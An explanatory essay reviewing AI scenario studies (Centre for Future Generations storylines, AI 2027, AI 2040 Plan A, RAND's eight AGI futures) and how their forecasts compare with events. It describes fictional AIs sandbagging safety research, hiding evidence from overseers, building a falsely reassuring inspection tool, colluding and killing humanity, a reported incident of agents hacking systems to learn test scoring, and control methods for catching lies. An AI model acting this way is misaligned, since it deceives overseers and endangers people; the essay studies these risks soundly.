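In this ending, the AI systems do roughly what their owners want, and the owners become too important to regulate. The Centre for Future Generations published two versions of it, in which Europe makes opposite choices.

In the web version, a 2027 American executive order bars cloud providers from hosting large training runs for open-weight models, and the US government claims the order also applies abroad. The European Commission responds by enforcing its digital laws more strictly, and two American companies suspend their European operations. By 2028 European businesses depend on the three that remain, which lobby for weaker rules and hint that they might leave too. The Commission refuses to give in, and within weeks American companies begin to pause their services across the EU. Europe struggles to keep essential digital systems working.

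In the version by Özcan and colleagues, the Commission gives in. Three American companies control about 85 per cent of the world market for advanced AI. When the EU tries to limit their use of personal data in training, they jointly warn that they may have to withdraw. Large European employers say a withdrawal would eliminate millions of jobs. After months of talks, the EU weakens its proposals in return for small concessions and calls the result a victory.

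The companies then repeat the tactic at home, against American states that want audits of the AI used in hiring and lending. No state wants to be the only one without AI services, so the companies can play them off against each other. By 2029 legislators avoid proposing anything that might provoke a withdrawal. Elections and courts continue, but a few companies can effectively veto laws, which is a clear loss of governance control.

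By 2028 in these two versions, the EU can keep either its rules or the services, but not both. It has another option in The Agent Economy, where a European company sells a competitive model. In that storyline, one American company carries out its threat to leave and the other four stay. A company whose customers can go elsewhere loses business by withdrawing, so the threat works best when all the suppliers make it at once. A competition authority therefore has reason to watch early for coordination between suppliers, while it can still risk punishing it.

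The tactic has real precedents. In its analysis of the storylines, the Centre for Future Generations points out that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions during negotiations.

### The experts and the limits of their advice

Twenty outside and in-house experts commented on the drafts. The team borrowed from the Delphi method, in which specialists give their views over several rounds. The team invited people from universities, civil society and government and, to avoid commercial influence, excluded anyone working in the AI industry. Experts received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in structured sessions that November. Some who missed the sessions sent comments between January and April 2025.

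Expert feedback changed at least one storyline considerably. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but experts argued that states might prefer a long, tense standoff, so the team gave Arms Race a second ending.

The published list has 18 names, three of them the think tank's own senior fellows. It also includes Hobbs and Docherty, from the OECD's 2026 exercise, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, so this set of scenarios isn't independent of the others either. Leaving out the industry is also a drawback, because several storylines depend on what companies can do with unreleased models, and their employees know most about that.

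The team admits that its judgements of plausibility were partly subjective, that grouping lost some variations, that some viewpoints were probably missing from the panel and that busy experts dropped out. It also left out most effects on particular industries. It added late events, such as the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to the stories without another structured round of feedback. The team decided against giving each scenario a likelihood because it wanted readers to think about every path.

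### Projections of computing power and automated research

To make the stories easier to compare, the team estimated two numbers for each year. One is the computing power used in the largest training run, starting from 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 3, which the team counts as the largest run of 2024. This figure then grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau, 3 in Big AI, 3.25 in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 in Take-off. These rates fall over time as electricity, chips and data become harder to get, and they fall fastest in Plateau.

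The figures for Take-off don't fit its story, in which the leading models of mid-2028 have used more than 10²⁹ operations. Four years of growth at 3.5 times a year, without any slowdown, would multiply the starting figure by about 150 and reach only 6.9 × 10²⁸. The storyline's list of assumptions has computing power growing more than fivefold a year, which would be enough to pass 10²⁹. Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting the later stages of training. Even in the fastest scenario, projected growth is slower than actual growth since 2010.

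The other number is a score on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI on seven machine learning research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means matching a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The team adds 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the slower storylines and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones, and expects scores to level off before 1.7. But its Take-off estimate for the end of 2025 is the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, 1.21, a rise of 0.46 in one year.

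The team calls its scores illustrative and sensibly recommends comparing trends across scenarios instead of relying on any single figure. But the scores are identical from 2029 onward in The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control, so readers cannot use them to tell the best ending from the worst.

### What has happened since April 2025

The team stopped updating the storylines in April 2025, so readers can now compare more than a year of each with what happened. Some predictions came true but don't show which storyline is closest to events. Even in Plateau, programmers routinely use AI agents by 2026. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged that May, which is about as much as a reader of any of the five storylines would have expected, or more.

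Of the five storylines, Plateau has matched events least well so far. In it, AI companies can't find the data or the money to train larger models by late 2026. But according to Tom's Hardware (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. A stall could still come later.

Events have been closer to the early part of Take-off. In that storyline, AI agents working under human supervision make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make that estimate. It also measures share of work rather than speed, so it can't be compared directly with the storyline's figure, but in both cases AI is contributing more to AI development.

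The closest match is with Diplomacy, and it came more than a year earlier than in the storyline. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test of their hacking skills. Nova was trying to make money for a user, whereas these agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. In both cases, agents broke into systems while pursuing a task that people had given them.

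Real governments have responded less forcefully than those in the story. In Diplomacy, the American and Chinese presidents have a hotline, and Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. But the fictional governments also fund joint safety research and later stop the release of more capable models. The main American measure so far is a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which six technology companies signed on 29 September.

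## AI 2027 and AI 2040: a single timeline told in detail

While the Centre for Future Generations wrote ten endings, the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, follows a single path in much greater detail. Its April 2025 forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), describes the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do instead.

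### One plausible step after another

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, used to work on AI governance at OpenAI and left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He had tried this kind of forecast before, in an August 2021 blog post called "What 2026 looks like". He described the most plausible next year, treated it as if it had happened, and then did the same for the year after. He meant to continue until AGI but stopped at 2026.

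The post appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. It correctly predicted AI models that reason in steps, the use of extra computing power to get better answers, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. It also got many things wrong, as the team behind *AI 2027* acknowledges. The post shows that the method can work, but not how often, because the team chose which successes to list. Some people who followed AI closely in 2021 may also have expected the same things.

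Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the new scenario in much the same way. They started with the period up to mid-2025, then wrote each following period until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style.

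AI 2027 has two endings. The first was written without a planned outcome, and in it AI kills nearly everyone. The second, more hopeful ending begins from the same starting point and was written by asking what would most likely leave people in control. The first is therefore a forecast, while the second is closer to backcasting, which starts from a desired result and works out a route to it.

Separate quantitative studies support the story. For the timeline, the group started from METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. It assumed that doubling times would keep shrinking and allowed for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. This gave a range of dates for the first "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming that an AI company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply.

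Another study covers the takeoff that follows. For each later milestone, the group estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then adjusted for how much AI would speed them up. If a step would take people five years and AI makes research 20 times as fast, it takes three months. These are the dates in the ending where the race continues:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
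|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the programming in AI research | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The speed of the takeoff in the story was roughly the group's median guess, but the group thought progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. A change that takes a year in the story could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

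The group measures the speed-up with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate in this part of the story, so when the multiplier reaches 10, overall progress is only about five times as fast.

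### From useful assistants to Agent-4

The leading company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain. Its AI agents bungle simple errands in 2025, but by early 2026 they make its algorithmic research 50 per cent faster. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, to help it pull ahead of China and its American competitors. The Chinese government gathers its best researchers into one project, led by a company called DeepCent, and in February 2027 it steals OpenBrain's Agent-2.

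In AI 2027, Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need computing power and each extra programmer helps less than the last.

Agent-3 also reasons by passing long lists of numbers back to itself, whereas the models of 2025 reasoned mostly by writing text. A model that chooses each word or part of a word from 100,000 options passes on at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information each time. Agent-3's lists could carry over a thousand times as much. Agent-3 can think for longer, but people can no longer read its thoughts. AI 2027 acknowledges that the first AI systems to automate research may still think in mostly honest English, and that this would make the story more optimistic.

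By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest, and for most subjects the training could not distinguish honest claims from claims that looked honest. Agent-4 wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoying constraint. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is going to let it design the next model, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4.

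When researchers at OpenBrain add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but the probes also give false alarms, so the evidence is inconclusive.

By now OpenBrain has escaped most outside checks. It had agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment and keeps its best models for internal use. Under new security rules, it has pushed out some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might leak. The public first hears about Agent-4 in October 2027, when a whistleblower gives an internal memo to the New York Times, and Congress responds with subpoenas.

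### A vote of six to four

The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The two endings of *AI 2027* differ in whether the committee votes 6–4 to continue or 6–4 to slow down. The evidence is the same in both, so two votes determine whether humanity survives.

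Congress and America's allies have no vote. In AI 2027, the committee votes to slow down because of public pressure and its own fears. The pressure comes largely from the leak, so the whistleblower may do more to bring about the better ending than any official safeguard.

If the committee votes to carry on, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 in November 2027. Agent-5 knows what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. It also builds a tool for inspecting AI that works in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the American president sees no reason to stop while his side is winning. According to AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping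 control, though most people notice only that the economy is booming.

Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart secretly agree to support each other against the humans. They encourage an arms race, which fills both countries with robot factories. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both are replaced by a jointly designed AI, which serves the two AIs rather than the two countries. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to further expansion, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons. The Loss of Control ending from the Centre for Future Generations has a similar joint successor, but Kokotajlo and Lifland advised on that project.

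If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who ask isolated copies from different weeks the same questions. The copies can't coordinate their lies, so they contradict each other. OpenBrain then shuts down Agent-4 and trains a replacement, Safer-1, that has to reason in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plans. It makes algorithmic research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

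The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months compared with the race, to April 2028. By then AI systems have written most of the tests of the newest model's safety, and the researchers know they have only one chance to get it right. They succeed, but AI 2027 explicitly does not recommend this course.

To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president invokes the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of five other American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. A committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the president, must approve any change to the AI's goals. Members can read each other's conversations with the AI, which stops any of them from secretly using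 it against the others but doesn't protect people outside the committee.

Elections continue, and the committee gives both main parties equal help from AI, but it does so by choice, after an argument and partly for fear of a whistleblower. It also releases a superintelligent model to the public with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. When the opposition candidate says that Congress should control the technology, the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins the election easily. By 2030 everybody has enough to live on, and AI has helped overthrow the Chinese government. People still control the American AI, but a small committee now holds the governance control that public institutions used to have.

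### How the forecast has held up

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the first part of the scenario with actual events. It found that, on the numerical predictions, progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as expected.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
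| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over the others | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the group combined its results. Seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, so the group averaged the results within each category first. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, including the one about AI agents that are useful but unreliable, although the group admits that some were easy.

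The programming score fell furthest short of its prediction, rising 2.5 points from 72 per cent instead of the expected 13. Flaws in the test may explain some of the shortfall. In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI found that at least 59 per cent of 138 problems that models often failed had flawed checks that reject correct solutions.

AI has also sped up AI research less than the scenario assumed, and this shortfall matters more because the rest of the story depends on that speed-up. AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed down experienced programmers. It has since said that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, and that the speed-up reached that level only in late 2025. Good measurements are scarce. Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI roughly doubled their coding speed, but research as a whole speeds up much less because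 experiments need computing power.

At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the 21 months between publication and January 2027 would become 32, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's median was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

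The group has since said that revenue is now further ahead of the forecast and that valuations look roughly on track. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

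### Disputes over the timeline and the story

Like the OECD's accelerating path, the timeline depends heavily on how quickly the doublings get shorter. Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks and a superhuman coder has to manage tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Getting from one to the other takes eleven doublings of task length. At a steady seven months each, they take 77 months, and at a steady four months, they take 44. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, they take about 27 months, over four years less than at the steady seven-month pace.

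Later measurements don't settle which assumption is right. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put it at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

The group's corrections show how fragile the model is. Its changes in July 2025 moved the median date back by a year and a half, and in December it replaced a graph that it had drawn incorrectly. Growth in the length of coding tasks was well behind the old curve, at 0.66 times the predicted pace, but slightly ahead of a central path from the same model, at 1.04 times.

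The title has also misled people. When the group published the scenario, it considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but its median dates were later, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 8 per cent in 2026, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 82 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year, and the median is the end of 2029. In November 2025 the group added a note to its website to clear this up.

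A vivid story makes such misunderstandings more likely. Each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story is right, but it can also make the story easier to believe. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says it is still valuable to work out a specific hypothesis, even an unlikely one. Readers who disagree can then point to the first step they reject, and the group planned to award prizes for the best alternative scenarios. This is a good answer for researchers, who will look for that step, but it is less reassuring if a minister remembers only the year and the ending.

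The authors also consider the later parts of the story much less certain. They based the events of 2025 and 2026 mainly on existing trends, but from late 2027 they have to guess the strategy of AI systems more capable than any person, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

Other critics reject the idea of a sudden transformation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. In their view, people and organisations take decades to change how they work, so even very capable AI would transform the economy gradually and leave institutions time to respond.

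This objection is weaker against the first half of *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain automates its own research and doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to change. It applies more to the robot economy, which produces a million robots a month by the end of 2028 in the race ending and sooner in the other. The authors concede that no industry has ever converted its factories so quickly, but reply that superintelligent managers could direct every worker and supplier at once. Nobody can test that yet.

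Better test scores alone may not settle such disputes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But people can also disagree about what a score means, which Epoch AI considers a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work. Both might correctly predict next year's scores and still disagree by many years about when AI will match people.

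According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice president, JD Vance. This doesn't show that Vance agreed with the scenario or changed any policy because of it.

### AI 2040: from forecast to recommendation

The AI Futures Project had promised to make recommendations because it endorsed neither ending of *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* presents them as a scenario that the group thinks should happen and considers plausible enough to aim for. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt (*AI 2040 Plan A thread*). In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

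Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). American leaders make only good choices, while everyone else behaves as realistically as the group can portray them, which includes cheating when it benefits them. The result is what Katzke called a theory of victory, told year by year and supported by more than a dozen supplements.

A recommendation is harder to check than a forecast. By 2028 anybody will be able to check whether AI took over its own development in 2027. If the United States never negotiates with China, that won't prove Plan A wrong, because Plan A recommends negotiations without predicting them. Readers can still question the predictions inside the plan, such as whether China would agree and whether inspectors would catch cheating. Kokotajlo wants people to use Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban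 on data centres or a retraining programme, voters can ask whether it would lead to an outcome as good as Plan A's.

| Step | What happens | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The US and China regulate advanced AI together | Both would rather have a tie than a race |
| Verification | Inspectors trace the chips and monitor the data centres | Few chips stay hidden, and the monitoring technology is ready |
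| Capability limit | AI improves slowly and stays short of superintelligence | Nobody can build superintelligence with a small number of chips |
| Wide distribution | Many companies and countries have advanced AI, and everyone shares the income | Governments pay people reliably, and open research doesn't help attackers too much |
| Lifting the limits | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Researchers learn to align it before the agreement breaks down |

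### Why the two governments might agree

In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Larsen says the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Alexander says China might accept this because its leaders have similar worries about losing control and disrupting society, and because they are currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

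Washington may be harder to persuade. In the race ending of AI 2027, China asks for a pause and the American president refuses. In the other ending, diplomats discuss a deal in December 2027 but do nothing, because neither government wants to give in or trusts the other to comply. Plan A avoids this problem by assuming wise American leaders. In reality, the two governments have agreed on an incident channel, which is far less than the plan requires.

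Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the terms of the deal are the obstacle. The plan would attract Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. This is probably the most serious objection, because better inspections can't resolve a dispute over who should be ahead. In the plan, American leaders accept the terms because they come to see that they can't control AI while the race continues. A president might accept a tie for that reason, but not if they expected to win the race safely.

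A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians will see AI in these terms by 2028. He also thinks an American government that feared AI companies would be more likely to take them over than to regulate them alongside China. The group's own forecast gives the second point some support, since the president comes close to nationalising the industry in the slowdown ending.

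### Counting the chips

Neither country would have to trust the other. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can control where new ones go. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors can trace the rest through sales records. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Owners would then have to move their chips to licensed sites, where both governments could monitor how companies use them.

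While drafting the plan, the group realised that it had scheduled a pause before anyone could verify it, because the monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. It therefore added an emergency programme to develop the technology earlier in the story. Kokotajlo, who discussed the method on a Lawfare podcast, calls this kind of checking "scenario scrutiny". Here it produced a recommendation that governments can act on now, by funding the research without waiting for a treaty.

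The plan assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5 per cent of its chips and uses them to build military AI. The group calculates that this project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. If progress depended only on computing power, 1.5 per cent of the chips would need about 67 years to do what all of them could do in one year. The group's estimate is much lower, presumably because better algorithms would help the hidden project too. If inspectors missed 5 per cent instead, the 67 years would fall to 20.

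### A limit on capability, and wide access below it

Companies in several countries continue to improve AI at the monitored sites, but the agreement bans runaway improvement of AI by AI. Regulators encourage the companies to make progress mainly by using more computing power, which inspectors can measure, rather than by finding better algorithms, which spread easily.

Research on algorithms has to be public, which makes it harder for a company to hide a dangerous discovery or for a government to train AI that is secretly loyal to it. The rule addresses a weakness of the earlier slowdown ending, in which a small committee controls everything. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes the idea because people could learn what is dangerous and stop doing it.

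The same openness helps people with bad intentions. A criminal could use a published discovery to improve a model he has already downloaded, and a hidden military project could use it too. If the policy turns out to be a mistake, nobody can make a published discovery secret again. Chip inspections would also fail if somebody found a way to build superintelligence on ordinary computers. Defenders of the plan reply that most advances in algorithms need large-scale computing power, and that companies will search less eagerly for discoveries they can't keep to themselves. These factors make a dangerous discovery less likely, but a single one could be enough to defeat the limits.

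Life would still change quickly under the limits on AI. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and average wealth rises about as much because each person receives a "citizen's dividend". But most people would then depend on the government for their income, and without jobs they couldn't strike if it stopped paying. The distribution of income would therefore need protection as strong as the limits on AI.

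### When to lift the limits

Alexander gives three reasons to use the ten years the plan holds AI below superintelligence and then move on, instead of trying to hold it there for fifty. First, treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Second, the hidden project keeps advancing. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, until a university might be able to train an AI that now needs a data centre the size of a city.

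Lifting the limits in 2040 is safe only if alignment research has advanced faster than AI itself, and somebody has to judge whether it has. Inspectors can't measure how well researchers understand a machine's goals the way they can count chips. Officials who want the benefits of superintelligence may also accept a weak argument that it is safe.

It is also unclear whether people would still be free to refuse by 2040, after living for years alongside millions of AI systems about as capable as themselves. In the earlier scenario, officials come to rely on AI advice within months and rarely overrule it. Plan A depends on people remaining much more independent for far longer.

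The main alternative is Plan S, which would stop the development of more advanced AI altogether. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, reports that the authors are fairly sympathetic to it. They think the choice depends on how long an agreement with China would last and how hard alignment is. If alignment takes thirty years and the agreement would last fifty, stopping is better. If the agreement would last only twelve, a complete stop might waste the best chance to develop AI carefully before the race resumed.

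Some supporters of a stop would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. One reply is that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then be more dangerous, because nobody else could match it. Supporters of a compromise would keep the factories but restrict computing power much more tightly than Plan A does, which they think could gain 15 to 30 years.

hardlyworking1 also wishes the authors had discussed what happens if AI advances more slowly than they expect. This is a reasonable concern about a group whose previous forecast ran ahead of events. If superintelligence were still thirty years away, the two countries would be spending money and political goodwill on inspections long before they needed them, and the agreement might collapse before the danger arrived.

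## RAND's eight AGI futures and shifts of power between states

Plan A would have the United States and China accept a tie. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND (2025), describes other possible outcomes for the two countries' power. Its eight futures differ in how many actors develop AGI and who gains power from it. The paper defines AGI, as Korinek does, as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can.

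### A grid with an outcome on one axis

Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, which RAND set out in 1993. Planners using this method list the assumptions behind a plan and choose signposts, early signs that an assumption is failing. The team assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. They reviewed the literature, drafted a few scenarios about the success or failure of governance, and discussed them in 26 confidential interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. The experts kept returning to the number of developers, so the team made that one of its two axes.

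The interviewers asked which draft was most likely, but RAND published no tally of the answers. The team chose the final eight futures for their impact, and some may be improbable.

| Future | Who develops AGI | Who gains power | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | The US and its allies | Allies agree on rules, adopt AGI quickly and keep advanced chips from rivals |
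| Cold War 2 | Several countries, with two in front | Rivals of the US | China draws level, and both sides arm themselves with AI |
| The Wild Frontier | Almost anyone | Companies, criminals and other non-state groups | AGI turns out to be cheap, and no government can control its spread |
| The Corked Bottle | Several countries | Nobody | A large malfunction leads to a treaty that restricts development |
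| The New '90s | The US | The US | The American government controls AGI and decides who may use it |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads | China | AGI makes surveillance and central control work better, while unemployment and unrest weaken the US |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | AGI systems | AGI systems work together and escape human control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The US leads | Nobody | China fears permanent decline and turns to force, perhaps over Taiwan |

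In most two-axis matrices, both axes are causes and the scenarios describe the results. RAND's second axis is itself an outcome. All four of its outcomes appear both with one leading developer and with several, so the grid can't show that the number of developers matters, although Pavel and colleagues call it perhaps the most crucial factor, based on the interviews. They also acknowledge that the axes affect each other, since a government can centralise development by restricting chips.

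An essay reposted by Kritik Bakış also derives eight worlds, but from three yes-or-no questions, including whether AI will reach superintelligence and whether China is really racing for the frontier. An official could look for evidence on either question today. RAND's grid suits someone who starts from a result, such as a stronger China, and wants to know what might cause it.

### The New '90s

In one of RAND's eight futures, American companies develop AGI in an unusually close partnership with their government. The technology is much better at finding holes in computer security than at repairing them, so the government controls it directly instead of letting it spread. Everyone else is more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. Pavel and colleagues suggest that possible reasons for this lead include security strict enough to prevent theft and export controls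 that keep China short of computing power.

AGI then speeds up research in biology, materials and manufacturing. The American economy and armed forces benefit, and the US government decides which other countries share in the gains. The name refers to the 1990s, when the United States had no serious rival.

A lot has to go right for this future to happen. The US must depend much less on its allies than in the coalition future, where it needs their help to block China's access to chips. AGI must do what its operators want without weakening the American state at home, and rivals must be too weak to object.

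That last assumption is the most doubtful, because Mushroom Cloud Computing starts from much the same position, with the US pulling ahead and restricting chips. In that future China reasons as Japan did before Pearl Harbor and decides that a dangerous war is better than certain decline. A policy that makes The New '90s more likely could therefore also make war more likely. Suppose export controls raise the chance of The New '90s by 20 percentage points and the chance of war by 4. The controls are worth having only if the harm from the war would be less than five times the benefit of The New '90s.

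### Cold War 2

AGI remains expensive in this future, so only large companies and states can build it. China develops an AGI roughly as good as the American one. RAND counts this as a gain for China because the US loses the clear economic and military lead it had. Both countries deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines around Taiwan and the South China Sea, where a mistake by one machine could start a fight. Each also tries to tie other countries to its own AGI.

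Both governments think slowing down is too risky, which leaves little room to cooperate on safety. Pavel and colleagues suggest that each side be more open about how it uses AI, and that experts outside government hold unofficial talks, which have eased rivalries in the past.

The two countries are also about equal in Plan A, but there the balance is supposed to keep people safe. Inspectors in Plan A can check what each side is building, whereas in Cold War 2 each side has to guess and will probably overestimate what the other is building.

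### The Corked Bottle

A malfunctioning AI does serious damage, for instance to critical infrastructure, and frightens governments into a treaty that restricts the development of more powerful AI and lets international monitors into data centres. The United States and China both sign but secretly continue development. Inspections are patchy, so each watches the other for indirect signs of cheating, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs or a sudden rise in economic growth.

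RAND classifies this future as "halted", although development has only slowed. The treaty keeps AGI away from terrorists and other non-state groups as long as AGI stays hard to build. It can't stop the two governments that matter most from developing AGI, so the institution meant to govern AI has lost control of its leading members.

Pavel and colleagues call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose developing AGI in secret gains a country 1 point and takes 3 from its rival, whatever the rival does. Both countries cheat, and each ends up 2 points worse off than if both had complied. But suppose each secret programme also has a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident that takes 10 points from both countries. A country that cheats now gains 1 point but loses an average of 2 to accidents from its own programme, so it does better to comply even if its rival doesn't. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium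 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers of this kind to a mathematical model of the race and concludes that they could make cooperation against proliferation possible. The danger only deters governments that believe in it. A leader who put the chance of an accident at 5 per cent would still cheat, because the expected loss of half a point would be smaller than the 1 point gained.

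### When AGI holds the power itself

In The AGI Coup, companies and armed forces that adopt AGI cautiously fall behind less cautious rivals. A few companies dominate the market, and their hurried safeguards fail. The AGI systems coordinate with each other, pursue their own goals and become so essential that people can't switch them off even after noticing that something is wrong. An alliance led by AGI becomes the most powerful actor in world politics.

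For AI systems to overthrow governments, Pavel and colleagues write, the systems would have to develop goals that conflict with people's, and human oversight would have to fail. Oversight might fail, they argue, because people tend to defer to a machine when they have to decide quickly or can't easily check its answer. It might also fail because some companies plan to use AI to supervise more advanced AI, so an early error could carry through to later systems. The systems would also have to collude on a much larger scale than researchers have yet seen, and together be powerful enough to succeed.

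RAND deliberately doesn't explain how the AGI coup would happen, because it doubts that human coups are much of a guide. That is honest, but it makes this future less useful to a planner than the Centre for Future Generations' Loss of Control storyline, where readers can find the moments when somebody might have acted differently. None of RAND's eight futures involves a small group inside a state using AGI to seize power.

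### How AGI would move power between states

Economic growth is the slowest of the mechanisms and may be the most important. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that keeps growing because the leader uses AI to earn more and reinvests the money in better AI. Whether the lead keeps growing depends on how soon others can follow. In a simple example, two economies start at equal size, and one grows at 10 per cent a year with AGI while the other grows at 3 per cent without it. If the second gets AGI after one year and then grows just as fast, it stays about 6 per cent smaller. If it takes ten years, the first economy is nearly twice as large by then.

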